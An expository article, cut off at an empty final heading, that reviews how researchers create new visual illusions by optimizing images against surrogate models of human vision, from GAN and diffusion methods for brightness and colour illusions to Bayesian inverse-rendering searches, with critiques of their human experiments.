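# Making new visual illusions by optimizing images against models

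## What it means to make an illusion by optimization

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual illusion as a mismatch between an image's physical properties and how people perceive it. Artists and vision scientists made most known illusions by hand, and people discovered a few by accident. Since about 2019, researchers have also produced them by optimization. A computer changes an image in small steps, runs each version through a model that stands in for human vision, and keeps the changes that bring the model's output closer to a chosen mistake. People who then look at the result sometimes make the same mistake.

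The easiest example to follow has two small squares of exactly the same grey, one on a black background and one on a white background. People see the square on white as darker, an illusion vision scientists call simultaneous contrast. Someone who wanted a stronger version could try changing the image by hand. Narrower grey patches strengthen the illusion, as Shi, Cui and colleagues found in *Effect of stimulus width on simultaneous contrast* (2013). So does replacing the sharp edge between the two backgrounds with a smooth gradient, according to *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O’Brien-Cornsweet illusions*.

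A computer can do the trial and error instead if it has a formula to stand in for the eye. A deliberately crude one could calculate a square's apparent brightness as its own value minus half the average value of the ground on its side of the picture, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both squares have the value 0.5. If the grounds start at 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.3 for the first square and 0.2 for the second, a difference of 0.1. For every pixel of the ground, the computer works out whether lightening or darkening it slightly would widen that difference. It shifts all of them a little in the better direction and repeats, keeping the squares fixed at 0.5. The search ends when the first ground is pure black and the second pure white, where the formula gives 0.5 for the first square and 0 for the second.

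This result is the textbook figure again, and less crude models can produce it too. When Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), removed the part of their system that kept the backgrounds varied, every image came out as a version of the two squares. The toy search also misses effects that its formula doesn't capture. A smooth gradient from black to white scores 0.25, half as much as the sharp step, so the search would reject the gradient even though it makes the illusion stronger for people. The grey of the squares doesn't affect the score, but *Empirical evaluation of computational models of lightness perception* notes that people see a larger illusion with darker targets.

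### The general recipe

In symbols, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in C} S(f(x))$$

where $x$ is the image and $f$ is the surrogate model, a computer model searched in place of human vision because a computer can query it cheaply. $S$ is a score for how much of the wanted effect appears in the model's output, and $C$ is the set of images that the search may use.

The image can be an array of pixels that the computer edits directly, or it can come from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In the second case, the search adjusts the generator, which can then produce many candidates. For the grey squares, the score is the model's response at one square minus its response at the other. The choice of surrogate matters much more. Gomez-Villa and colleagues tried a small network trained to remove blur and noise from images and an older filter model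 that vision scientists had built to reproduce human brightness judgements.

The search method depends on whether the surrogate is differentiable, meaning that calculus can give the effect of each pixel on the score. If it is, the computer follows the slope, as in the toy example. This is called gradient descent because, by convention, the computer minimizes the negative of the score. If the surrogate is not differentiable, the computer can use an evolutionary search, which makes a batch of images, scores them, keeps the best, varies those and scores again. This takes many more queries but needs only a score from the surrogate. Communications of the ACM described a system with such a loop, in which a judging model rated the strength of each candidate and the ratings went back to the model that made the candidates.

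The constraint $C$ prevents the search from ending at a useless or familiar extreme. In the squares example, it fixes the two targets and lets only the surround change. Gomez-Villa and colleagues added a second network that learned to tell generated backgrounds from real textures or photographs, and they penalized the generator for backgrounds that this network recognized as generated. Such a pair of competing networks is a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

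The last step is a test on people. Without it, all anyone has established is that the image misleads the surrogate.

### Adversarial examples, transfer and diffusion models

Most of these methods come from work on fooling image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered or built by optimization to make a model give a wrong answer. Usually, the attacker adds a small change $\eta$ to a correctly classified image and keeps the size of $\eta$ within a fixed bound, called the perturbation budget. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans, gives the two common measures of that size, the Euclidean length of the whole change and the largest change to any single pixel. It adds that many applications also require that a human observer still read the altered image correctly.

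Makers of illusions want adversarial examples that also fool people, which are defective under that condition. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes its illusions as adversarial examples for a model of human perception. These illusions must transfer, which means that an image optimized against one system also affects another, here a human viewer.

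It is never safe to assume that an image optimized against a surrogate model will have the same effect on people, because a search for high scores tends to settle on images where the surrogate is wrong. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for images optimized against four classifiers that had been trained to withstand adversarial examples. On those images, each targeted classifier agreed with people's choice of category at about chance level, although the people agreed substantially with one another.

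A diffusion model, by contrast, is an image generator that starts from random noise, estimates which part of the current image is noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a coherent picture remains. *The Art of Deception* (2024) treats this process as a possible model of human vision, but most illusion makers use it simply to generate images. A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image to match a written description, which is useful when one image has to match two descriptions.

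### Three results that share a name

Researchers use the word "illusion" for outcomes that have rather little in common.

The grey squares are a misjudgement illusion, in which viewers get a physical property wrong. A measurement can prove the error, which is the strongest kind of evidence that an image misleads people.

A category shift is a change in what object people report after someone has altered an image. In the first experiment of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, participants saw a picture briefly and chose between its true class and a class towards which the researchers had pushed a group of neural networks. They picked the false class more often than with control images. Such a difference in frequency can be real even if most people still name most of the pictures correctly and no one has the experience of seeing the wrong object.

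Ambiguous pictures support two or more recognizable readings. The standard example is Rubin's drawing of a vase that is also two faces, and *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* describes such figures as open to mutually exclusive interpretations. Nobody who sees the vase is mistaken, so the psychologist Richard Gregory listed ambiguity separately from distortion, paradox and fiction in his classification of illusions, which *The Nature of Illusions* reproduces. If a machine makes a picture that looks like one animal upright and another upside down, it has solved a hard design problem. Viewers who name both animals confirm that the design works, but they have not come to believe anything false about the picture.

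### New pictures and new kinds of illusion

A "new" illusion can be a new instance of a known pattern or a new kind of pattern, a distinction Robert Max Williams drew in his January 2018 blog post *Adversarial Examples for human vision*. He thought a new kind took great skill and luck, and he guessed that people knew of perhaps fewer than a hundred kinds.

A program can easily make new versions of a known illusion. The code behind *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) draws 25 known illusions from a few parameters, and changing a parameter produces a new image. For the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads on the ends of equal lines make them look unequal, the parameters include the length and angle of the fins. The test images for *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) came from a similar program with two main settings, one for how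 strongly the context should distort the comparison and one for how much the compared items really differ. Both programs rely on figures that people had already discovered, so neither searches for anything or contains a model of a viewer.

New kinds of illusion are harder to make and also harder to recognize, because whether an illusion counts as a new kind depends on how one sorts illusions. *When is an illusion not an illusion?* contrasts sorting by what people misperceive (size, colour, motion) with sorting by cause. Under the first scheme, an odd mottled texture that makes two equal greys look different is a brightness illusion, like the textbook squares. Under the second, it counts as new only if a different process in the visual system produces it, and an optimizer outputs only a picture, not an explanation of why it works. The illusions that Gomez-Villa and colleagues call novel and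 Chandra and colleagues call new are new pictures that mostly rely on familiar effects, such as brightness contrast or the eye's correction for coloured light.

### What a test on people needs

Suppose a search has produced an image and viewers respond to it as hoped. Several duller explanations remain.

An image's effect on viewers might have nothing to do with the optimization. Any added pattern can make a picture harder to read, so an untouched photograph is a poor comparison. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* instead used a control in which the same pattern was flipped top to bottom and laid over the same photograph. The flip preserves the pattern's size and overall statistics but largely destroys its effect on the networks. For the Rotating Snakes, a still design of rings that seem to turn, *Do vision models perceive illusory motion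 in static images like humans?* (2026) describes controls that keep the layout and colours but shuffle the order of light and dark within each repeating unit, which removes the gradients that drive the motion. Chandra and colleagues mixed in images that had scored badly in their model. For misjudgement illusions, *The Nature of Illusions* recounts Dejan Todorović's scheme, which combines contexts that do and do not induce the illusion with targets that are equal and unequal. The unequal pairs identify viewers who have simply learned to answer "they're the same".

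Guessing is also a worry, because a viewer who sees nothing will still be right half the time when there are two possible answers. The choice of answers matters too. If a picture is mostly yellow and one of the two labels names something yellow, people can choose it without seeing the object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, participants chose between the label a network had given to an image and another label drawn at random from the set. In the first experiment, they actively rejected the network's label for only 3 of 48 images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* showed that agreement between people and networks depended on which images the experimenters chose and which answers they allowed, and that it fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for such factors.

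Gomez-Villa and colleagues gave viewers three choices: the left square is lighter, the right square is lighter, or there is no visible difference. One third is a misleading baseline because viewers who see no difference can say so instead of guessing. Comparing how often viewers chose the predicted side with how often they chose the opposite side is more informative.

The kind of claim a result can support depends on how long people view the image. Chandra and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, in which images optimized against ten networks led people to the same wrong labels when shown for 60 to 70 milliseconds, but not when shown for longer. Such brief errors are still interesting, but they differ greatly from the illusion of the grey squares, which keep looking different however long people look at them.

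Finally, readers need to know how many candidates the researchers discarded. Chandra and colleagues report this. For their colour illusions, they ran the search from 30 random starting points, found that most runs ended in one of three types, and chose two examples of each by hand, so participants saw six. For faces that seem to change expression with the lighting, they ran 100 searches, judged about a tenth of the results compelling, and printed the best three. A hand-picked set can show that a search is able to find illusions, but measuring how often it finds them requires testing a random sample. Gomez-Villa and colleagues did this by drawing 100 images at random from the candidates that their model had passed as illusions.

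### The attempt of 2018

In *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to generate new illusions without a surrogate. They collected 6,725 images from two websites and picked out 500 with an obvious effect. (Their counts for the two sites, 6,436 and 1,454, add up to more than 6,725, and they don't explain the difference.) They trained a GAN on a hand-picked subset for seven hours and reported that it produced "nothing of value".

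The set-up was partly to blame. *Data Download and Initial Neural Network Training Results*, a blog post by Williams from that April, reports an earlier failure with the full collection. He had completed only one run, the pictures in each batch came out identical, and he suspected his choice of settings. The journal version, *Optical Illusion Images Dataset* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2019), adds that the software ran on its default settings and that many images in the collection contained no illusion, among them photographs of how someone had built an "impossible" object.

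The deeper problem, which better settings would not have fixed, is that a GAN trained on a collection of illusions learns to make pictures that resemble the collection, and resemblance is a poor guide to whether an illusion works. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a pattern named Skye's Oblique Grating. If half of its small check marks are left unrotated, the illusion vanishes, but a model that had only memorized the look of the pattern might still label it an illusion. An artist would see at once that the illusion was gone. Their generator had no such check, and they doubted that any collection of illusions could make up for it. They suggested either having a person give feedback during training or learning an accurate proxy for human vision and trying to deceive it. Gomez-Villa and colleagues took up the idea of a proxy the following year, using ready-made vision models.

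## Brightness and colour illusions made with image generators

Phantasmagoria, a system Gomez-Villa and colleagues built in 2019, makes one kind of picture, in which two identical patches on a patterned surround are arranged so that people see them as different. *On the synthesis of visual illusions using deep generative models* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2022) extended the system to other image generators and added a second search method. In December 2024, Gomez-Villa and a partly new team applied the idea to diffusion models. All of these pictures are meant as misjudgement illusions.

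### The illusion meter

A generator turns 100 random numbers into a small textured image, which serves as the surround. The program pastes two squares of the same grey onto it, one on the left and one on the right, and runs the picture through a vision model. The model outputs a slightly altered version of the whole picture, in which the two squares usually no longer match. The size of the mismatch is the score. Gomez-Villa and colleagues call the vision model and the scoring formula together the "illusion meter".

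For a grey image, let $u$ be the processed picture, $R$ and $L$ the pixels of the right and left targets, and $M$ the number of pixels in each target. The score is the difference between the two averages:

$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in R} u(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in L} u(j)$$

A positive score predicts that people will see the right square as lighter. For colour, the formula applies the same subtraction to individual channels. It compares the red values to make the right patch look redder, and adds the differences in red and green to make it look yellower. It ignores the remaining channels, so a patch optimized to look redder may also look lighter or more saturated, as Gomez-Villa and colleagues expected.

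Vision scientists have not settled how to do this subtraction. A vision model's output is rarely uniform inside a target. Researchers usually plot the processed brightness along a line through both targets and judge from the curve whether the illusion is present, but an optimizer needs a single number. The 2019 system compared the central areas of the targets, and the 2022 version averaged over each whole target. Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is reliable. They sketch curves that clearly show the illusion, although comparing the central pixels would miss it and comparing the averages might too.

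### Two stand-ins for human brightness vision

For the images they tested on people, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used two surrogates with very different origins.

Barbara Blakeslee and Mark McCourt published the ODOG ("oriented difference of Gaussians") model in 1999. A difference of Gaussians is a filter that subtracts a broad blur of the image from a narrow one, so it responds where a spot differs from its surroundings. ODOG applies many such filters, of several sizes and orientations, and combines their responses into a map of predicted brightness. On the textbook figure, a filter centred on the grey square with the white background subtracts a lot of white and gives a low response, so the model predicts that the square looks dark. The toy formula in the previous section did much the same with a single filter. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across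 Architectures* (2026) uses a later relative of ODOG that also normalizes the filter responses by division, and notes that it applies only to greyscale pictures. Vision scientists tune models of this kind to match human responses under specific conditions.

RestoreNet is a very small network, with a single hidden layer of eight channels, that Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained to remove blur and noise from images, using no human data. There are two arguments for why it might still make human mistakes. One is that the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex, may also clean up the signal from the eye. The other is that any system tuned to ordinary scenes will make systematic errors on pictures with unusual statistics, and two systems tuned to the same scenes may make the same errors. Both arguments are plausible, but neither guarantees that the network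 and a person will make the same error on a particular picture.

*The Art of Deception* later tested both stand-ins on 22,366 greyscale pictures of five known types of brightness illusion, each with a marked region that people see as darker than it is. At the most lenient of three thresholds, ODOG got 72% of the pictures right and RestoreNet 75%. These scores are not impressive, because an autoencoder, a network that only compresses an image and rebuilds it, got 73%. At the strictest threshold, which required a larger darkening, ODOG fell to 37% and RestoreNet to zero. ODOG used the same parameters for all the pictures and might have done better if tuned separately for each type of illusion.

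### Searching a generator, or retraining it

The 2022 paper describes two ways to use the meter. The simpler one keeps the generator fixed and searches over its input. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained one GAN on photographs of human faces and another on cat faces. They then used gradient steps to adjust the generator's random input until the face it produced, with two grey squares pasted on it, got a high score.

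For this experiment they replaced the restoration network with VGG16, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. VGG16 doesn't output a picture, so they could not subtract one target square from the other and instead compared the statistics of the network's internal responses around the two targets, in its first four layers. With this measure they could search for targets that look different, but could not specify which should look lighter. In the resulting faces, one target tends to sit in a dark region and the other in a light one, as in the textbook illusion with squares. The generator could only make faces, so the dark region is often hair.

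This method is quick and works with any ready-made generator, but each run yields a single picture. The alternative is to retrain the generator itself, after which it can produce as many illusions as anyone wants. Its training then has to balance two aims:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{GAN}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{illusion}}$$

The first term is the GAN's penalty for surrounds that look generated. The second is the illusion meter's output, averaged over a batch of images. Training lowers the total, so the illusion term must enter with its sign reversed, which the printed formula omits. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\alpha = 0$, the surrounds no longer resemble the training images. As $\alpha$ grows, they look more natural, but eventually the illusion disappears. Gomez-Villa and colleagues had no general rule for choosing $\alpha$, so they tuned it by hand and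 settled on 0.001. Because the two terms are on different scales, this value alone doesn't show how much natural appearance counted.

Within these limits, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used the system to make lightness illusions with squares, rings and long bars as targets (the bars worked slightly less well), and colour illusions starting from blue, yellow and red patches. They also made some examples of assimilation, the opposite of contrast, in which a patch looks more like its surround, so grey on white looks lighter. Assimilation depends on how fine the pattern appears to the viewer, and they advised readers who could not see the effect to zoom out.

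In one variant, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used two identical striped patches as targets and scored the difference in their contrast after processing by the vision model, so that one set of stripes should have looked fainter than the other. They report that the illusion works with stripes at 0° and 90°. With stripes at 45°, the search put a finer pattern around one patch and a coarser one around the other, as before. The model's output showed the effect, but they concede that it is too weak for a human observer, which the score could not have revealed because it was based only on the model's output.

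### What ten observers reported

The formal test covered only lightness illusions with square targets. Gomez-Villa and colleagues randomly drew 100 images, 50 from each surrogate, taking them from different stages of training for variety. Ten people, none of them an author, sat 50 centimetres from a calibrated monitor and looked at each image once, for as long as they liked. They said which square was lighter or that they saw no difference. The experimenters randomized which side should look lighter.

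| Surrogate | Predicted square lighter | No difference | Opposite square lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODOG | 71.2% | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| RestoreNet | 67.8% | 24.0% | 8.2% |
| Both together | 69.5% | 22.8% | 7.7% |

Of the 1,000 answers in the last row, 695 were in the predicted direction, 228 were "no difference" and 77 were in the opposite direction. When people saw a difference, they agreed with the model nine times out of ten, whereas guessing would have split those answers evenly. The effect remained when Gomez-Villa and colleagues counted both "no difference" and opposite answers as failures. People had unlimited time, so these are not fleeting errors.

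The optimization's contribution is less clear. Every image in the test had already passed the meter, and neither the preprint nor the journal paper reports any controls made without optimization. Random textures are seldom symmetrical, so two grey squares pasted onto one will often have backgrounds of different brightness and look different without any optimization. Generating textures at random and keeping those with the highest ODOG scores might give a result not far from 70%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both models can predict which square people will see as lighter, at least in images where the models predict a clear difference, but weaker evidence that the search helped.

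In the 2022 paper, Gomez-Villa and colleagues checked whether the contrast around the squares could explain the results. They dropped images in which this contrast, measured in windows of two sizes, was below 2% or 5%, and found the same trend. But this keeps the images in which ordinary simultaneous contrast should be strongest. A test of whether the textures have any effect beyond that would ideally use images whose two grounds have the same average brightness.

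ODOG's small lead over RestoreNet isn't enough to rank one above the other. Gomez-Villa and colleagues also say this, because they balanced the loss by hand and could not know whether they had found the best setting for either model. They thought such tests could help researchers choose between vision models, though a conclusive comparison would need images designed to distinguish the two models.

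### Making a surround more or less likely

Hirsch and Tal (2020), in *Color Visual Illusions*, objected that the earlier framework's results depend on which vision model is used and how the losses are weighted. They instead used only the likelihood that a small image patch occurs in natural scenes. Their approach is based on a theory that people see a patch according to how its value ranks among the values that usually occur in that context.

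The likelihood estimates came from a normalizing flow trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches from a large collection of scene photographs. A flow is a reversible network that converts an image patch $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ that follow a bell curve. This lets it compute an exact likelihood for any patch.

To explain an illusion, Hirsch and Tal keep the surround fixed, fill its centre with each of the 256 possible grey values in turn, and use the flow to compute the likelihood of each version. From these likelihoods they compute the percentile rank of the actual grey, which is the share of the total likelihood at or below that grey value. The theory predicts simultaneous contrast because the most likely centre on a dark background is also dark, so a middle grey ranks high there and should look light. On a bright background the same grey ranks low and should look dark.

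The same calculation accounts for White's illusion. Grey blocks interrupt the bars of a black-and-white grating, and those in the white bars look darker than those in the black bars. Simple contrast predicts the opposite, because a block in a white bar has mostly black along its edges. In the flow model, the gap in a white bar is most likely to contain white, so grey ranks low there and should look dark, as it does. The Hermann grid, where illusory grey blobs appear at the crossings of white lines on black, requires an additional assumption. Hirsch and Tal imitate the coarser resolution of peripheral vision by shrinking the picture to half its width.

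To make illusions, they run the flow in both directions. They take a photograph, mark a target area that must not change, and cut the rest into overlapping pieces. Each piece becomes a list $z$, which they shift by

$$z' = z - \eta\, z\, e^{-z^2/2}$$

before turning it back into pixels and averaging the overlaps. A positive $\eta$ moves the numbers towards the centre of the bell curve and makes the piece more typical. A negative $\eta$ makes it less typical. Hirsch and Tal used 0.6 for one copy of the photograph and −0.8 for another. Set side by side, the two copies contain exactly the same target, which is supposed to look different in each.

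Unlike Phantasmagoria, this method uses a real photograph as the surround and allows a target of any outline. It takes one step towards higher or lower likelihood and relies on the theory to predict how the target will look, without measuring it. The paper reports no tests on people and leaves quantitative evaluation to future work. It shows a selection of results, with a request that readers view them on a computer screen.

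### Running a diffusion model backwards

Gomez-Villa's group turned to diffusion models because of the same view of illusions as misreadings of statistically unusual pictures. Their paper, *The Art of Deception*, appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in June 2025.

A diffusion model normally goes from noise to picture. One deterministic variant, DDIM, can also go from picture to noise, in a procedure that researchers call inversion. If $z_0$ is the original picture, step $t$ gives

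$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's noise estimate and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that shrinks as the steps go on. The picture fades and the noise estimate takes its place. Since this noise comes from the model and not from a random number generator, it depends on the picture, and in particular on what surrounds each patch.

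*The Art of Deception* describes what happens when Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, processes the two equal grey squares in this way. The team stopped after 3, 10 and 20 steps and converted each intermediate result back into a visible image. The square on white became darker than the one on black, which is also how people misperceive them. In other pictures, patches that were physically different became more alike, much as people see an object's colour as roughly constant under different lights.

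On the collection of 22,366 brightness illusions, ten steps of inversion got all of the pictures right at the most lenient threshold and 84% at the strictest, where ODOG got 37%. However, the score compares each marked region only with its own original value, and people see all of the marked regions as darker, so a process that simply darkened the entire picture would also get full marks. (The printed formula uses the absolute size of the change, which cannot distinguish darker from lighter, although the text makes the intention clear.) The example of the two squares is better evidence, because uniform darkening could not make equal squares differ.

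To address such concerns, a later paper, *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, compares trained networks with untrained ones to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. It also compares illusions with random images that have the same layout of measured regions. The reason inversion shifts the patches is still open to interpretation. *The Art of Deception* proposes that the model has learned to map natural images to noise and distorts anything else towards what it has learned. This explanation fits the examples but is hard to test directly.

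### Steering the generator towards an illusion

Other researchers had already prompted Stable Diffusion for brightness illusions with suitable keywords. According to *The Art of Deception*, this produced conventional gratings and black-and-white patterns in which the illusion had no specified location. With the new method, a user first chooses the target regions, the true colour of the targets and the colour each should appear to have, then writes an ordinary prompt for the rest of the picture. One published example used the prompt "photo of many happy dogs together".

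At every denoising step the program adds the target colour to the half-finished picture $z_t$ inside each region. Call the result $z_t^{+}$. It then calculates the average value $m_c$ of each colour channel $c$ within region $r_p$ and compares it with the desired appearance $k_c^p$:

$$L_{\text{VI}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{c}\left| m_c(z_t^{+}, r_p) - k_c^p \right|$$

Another term, $L_{\text{sim}}$, is meant to stop the target regions from looking out of place. It measures how far the half-finished picture inside each region is from the target's true colour. The total loss is $\gamma L_{\text{VI}} + \beta L_{\text{sim}}$, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ in the experiments. Each denoising step makes five small corrections to the half-finished picture to reduce this loss. As the formulas are written, these corrections change only pixels inside the target regions. The surround changes because the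 next denoising step redraws the whole picture.

The team used DeepFloyd, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. The targets start at 6 by 6 pixels, and a second network enlarges the image until they measure 24 by 24. That network may change the targets' colour, so the program pastes the flat targets in again at the end to guarantee that they are physically equal.

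### A test with controls

For the human test, the team made 40 optimized images, with red, green, blue or grey targets, and 40 control images that were not optimized to make the targets look different. Fifteen observers with normal colour vision sat in a room with dim, controlled lighting. They saw the images one at a time in random order and said whether the two targets in each were identical or different.

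Observers answered "different" for an average of 64% of the optimized images and 13% of the controls. The medians were 67% and 7%. *The Art of Deception* does not specify whether these are medians over images or over observers, but they are probably over images, since they correspond to ten and one out of 15 people. The standard deviations, 16 and 14 percentage points, are small compared with the 51-point gap between the means.

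This fills the main gap in the earlier experiment. Pasting equal patches into a generated picture rarely, if ever, makes people think they differ, and the steering raises the rate about fivefold. But nobody asked the observers how the targets differed, so the result doesn't show that the patch meant to look redder did look redder. The earlier test was stronger on that point because it counted opposite answers separately. The paper also doesn't mention any pairs that really were different, like those in Todorović's scheme, or give separate figures for grey and coloured targets.

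The supplement to *The Art of Deception* reports how many generated images ODOG classified as illusions at different weights $\gamma$ on the illusion term. At the strictest threshold, the share rose from 0.29% with no weight to 22.9% at $\gamma = 0.3$ and 61% at $\gamma = 1$. CIWaM, a classical vision model that can also handle colour, showed a similar rise, from 0.46% to 15% and then 40%. The search had not used either model, so the illusions transferred from a diffusion model to two quite different systems. The lenient threshold is much less useful because ODOG classified 68% of the images as illusions even without the illusion term, while people found a difference in only 13% of their controls.

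The method has trouble with some kinds of picture because inversion gradually destroys the image, so small regions can disappear before anyone can measure a shift in them. The user also fixes the target positions in advance, so the generator has to fit the scene around them. The team would prefer a version that finds suitable positions from the prompt.

### New pictures of known effects

The pictures are new, but the evidence suggests that the GAN did not find a new effect. It went back to producing the textbook squares when Gomez-Villa and colleagues set the weight of the background term too low, even before they removed the term entirely. They note that this textbook version gives people a very strong illusion. Keeping the search from reaching it made the test images more varied but the illusions weaker. In 2022 Gomez-Villa and colleagues wrote that, with standard distance measures in the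 meter, the technique is just a way to obtain "different versions of preexisting illusions".

As with the toy formula, putting a dark background on one side and a light one on the other raises the score very effectively, and nothing in the optimization favours a subtler effect. A different scoring model might produce other kinds of illusion, and the 2022 paper suggests several. Models of how texture affects apparent spacing and orientation could replace the brightness models, and filter models that account for the Müller-Lyer illusion could guide a search for illusions of shape. These proposals still start from effects that vision scientists have already described.

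Later work has often done the reverse, using illusions to examine models. *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2025) uses an automated system to generate 19,000 realistic colour illusions and tests whether models that answer questions about images share the human bias. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites the diffusion result as one of several cases in which networks reproduce human illusions, and looks for further human biases in the losses of image generators. If networks and people share more errors than have been catalogued, such studies could supply better surrogates for human perception in the search for new illusions.

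Gomez-Villa told Communications of the ACM, in *Fooling You, Fooling Me*, that "the tricky part was to discover the initial phenomenon", which would mean "learning new rules of visual perception". She hopes that generators trained with flow matching, a more efficient technique, will replicate human vision well enough to reveal something completely new. A surrogate like ODOG seems unlikely to do this, because scientists tuned it to human brightness judgements. RestoreNet and the diffusion models are more promising, because no one fitted them to known illusions and they might share a human error that no one has noticed. To find such an error, a search would have to rule out familiar illusions. One way, which none of these studies tried, is to keep the average brightness around both targets equal, so that only the arrangement of the texture could make them look different.

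## Illusions found by searching a Bayesian model of perception

ODOG and the image generators reproduce some human errors without explicit assumptions about the scene behind a picture. In 2022, Chandra and colleagues instead used surrogates that include such assumptions. These are short programs that encode what a viewer assumes about objects and lighting, then infer which scene most probably produced an image.

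Chandra and colleagues wanted a systematic way to find more images like "The Dress", a 2015 photograph whose effect people discovered by accident. Most people see a blue and black dress, but roughly a third confidently see a white and gold one.

### Perception as inference

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the lighting. A surface that reflects 40% of the blue light falling on it sends the eye as much blue as one that reflects 80% under half the illumination. An image alone therefore can't determine an object's colour, so the viewer has to rely on some expectation about the lighting.

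Bayesian models of vision treat this as a problem in probability. For an image $i$ and a possible scene $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid i) = \frac{P(i \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(i)}$$

$P(s)$ is the prior, the probability of each scene before the image is seen. Daylight, for example, is more probable than bright green light. $P(i \mid s)$ is the probability that scene $s$ would produce image $i$, allowing for noise in the eye or camera. The model multiplies the two and divides by $P(i)$, which makes the probabilities of all scenes add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each scene given the image.

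In computer graphics, rendering means producing an image from a scene, so perception, which infers the scene from the image, is inverse rendering. Chandra and colleagues invert this again by searching for an image from which the model will infer a chosen scene, or any wrong one. They call this "inverse inverse rendering", following a 2002 course on depiction by Frédo Durand and colleagues. Caricaturists do something similar by hand when they distort a face so that people recognize the sitter more easily.

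### The thermometer

Chandra and colleagues introduce the method with an example without images. Summer highs in San Francisco follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 degrees Fahrenheit and a standard deviation of 5. An old thermometer adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. The problem is to work out what its owner should believe the temperature is when it shows 100.

With bell curves, the best estimate is an average of the prior mean and the reading, each weighted by one over its variance. For a reading $m$, the expected true temperature $T$ is

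$$E[T \mid m] = \frac{70/5^2 + m/2^2}{1/5^2 + 1/2^2} = \frac{280 + 25m}{29}$$

A reading of 100 gives an estimate of 95.86. The owner should believe that the day is very hot, but that the thermometer is probably reading a little high.

Setting the formula equal to 100 shows that the thermometer would have to read 104.8 for its owner to believe the temperature is 100 degrees. An illusion maker solves the same kind of reverse problem for images.

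The formula can also be used to predict which mistakes a search will find. If the thermometer is exactly right, the owner's estimate is too low by $4(m-70)/29$, which is nothing at 70 degrees, 4.1 at 100 and 4.8 at 104.8. The owner's uncertainty stays at about 1.9 degrees whatever the reading. A search for the largest confident mistake would therefore lead to the rarest temperatures, those furthest from 70 degrees. For images, the equivalent is a rare scene that looks like a common one.

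### Sending a gradient through the inference

Realistic scenes have no such formula, so the program has to estimate the posterior by sampling. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats each possible scene as a position in a landscape, with probable scenes in the valleys. The program gives a particle a random push, simulates its motion for a fixed time, records its position, and pushes it again. The particle spends more time in the valleys, so the recorded positions approximate the posterior.

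For the thermometer, the position is a guess at the temperature $T$, and the height of the landscape is

$$U(T) = \frac{(T-70)^2}{50} + \frac{(m-T)^2}{8}$$

With momentum $v$ and a small step size $\varepsilon$, a simplified step of the simulation is

$$T' = T + \varepsilon v, \qquad v' = v - \varepsilon\left[\frac{T'-70}{25} - \frac{m-T'}{4}\right]$$

The reading $m$ appears in the second equation. Raising it by one degree adds $\varepsilon/4$ to the momentum, which moves the particle slightly higher on the next step. If the random pushes stay fixed, the program can use calculus to track this effect through every step to the recorded temperatures and their average. The resulting derivative gives the direction to change the reading, or the image, to shift the inferred answer.

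One step in standard HMC doesn't allow this. After each trajectory, the algorithm accepts or rejects the new position to correct for imprecision in the simulation. A yes-or-no decision has no slope, so Chandra and colleagues left this step out, which slightly biased the samples. The results were still close. Their program estimated 95.96 for the first question, and 100 steps of gradient descent gave 104.804 for the second.

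Memory was the bigger obstacle. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute such slopes, works backward through a calculation and needs its intermediate values. The thermometer example took 1,000 samples with 300 simulation steps each, or 300,000 steps for one inference. When the unknown is a scene, the calculation also has to render images, and storing all the intermediate values soon becomes impractical.

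The solution works because the simulated motion has no friction and can run backwards. Given $T'$ and $v'$, the program can solve the second equation for $v$ and then the first for $T$, so it can discard the intermediate values and recompute them as backpropagation reaches them. This takes more time but saves memory. Dougal Maclaurin and colleagues developed this trick in 2015 to tune the settings for training neural networks.

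Chandra and colleagues built all this into a small programming language. A user describes how a scene comes about and how it produces an image, usually in a few lines, and the language computes the inference and its gradient. It can't yet handle unknowns that have no intermediate values, such as the choice between "vase" and "faces" in Rubin's vase.

### Erasers whose colour people dispute

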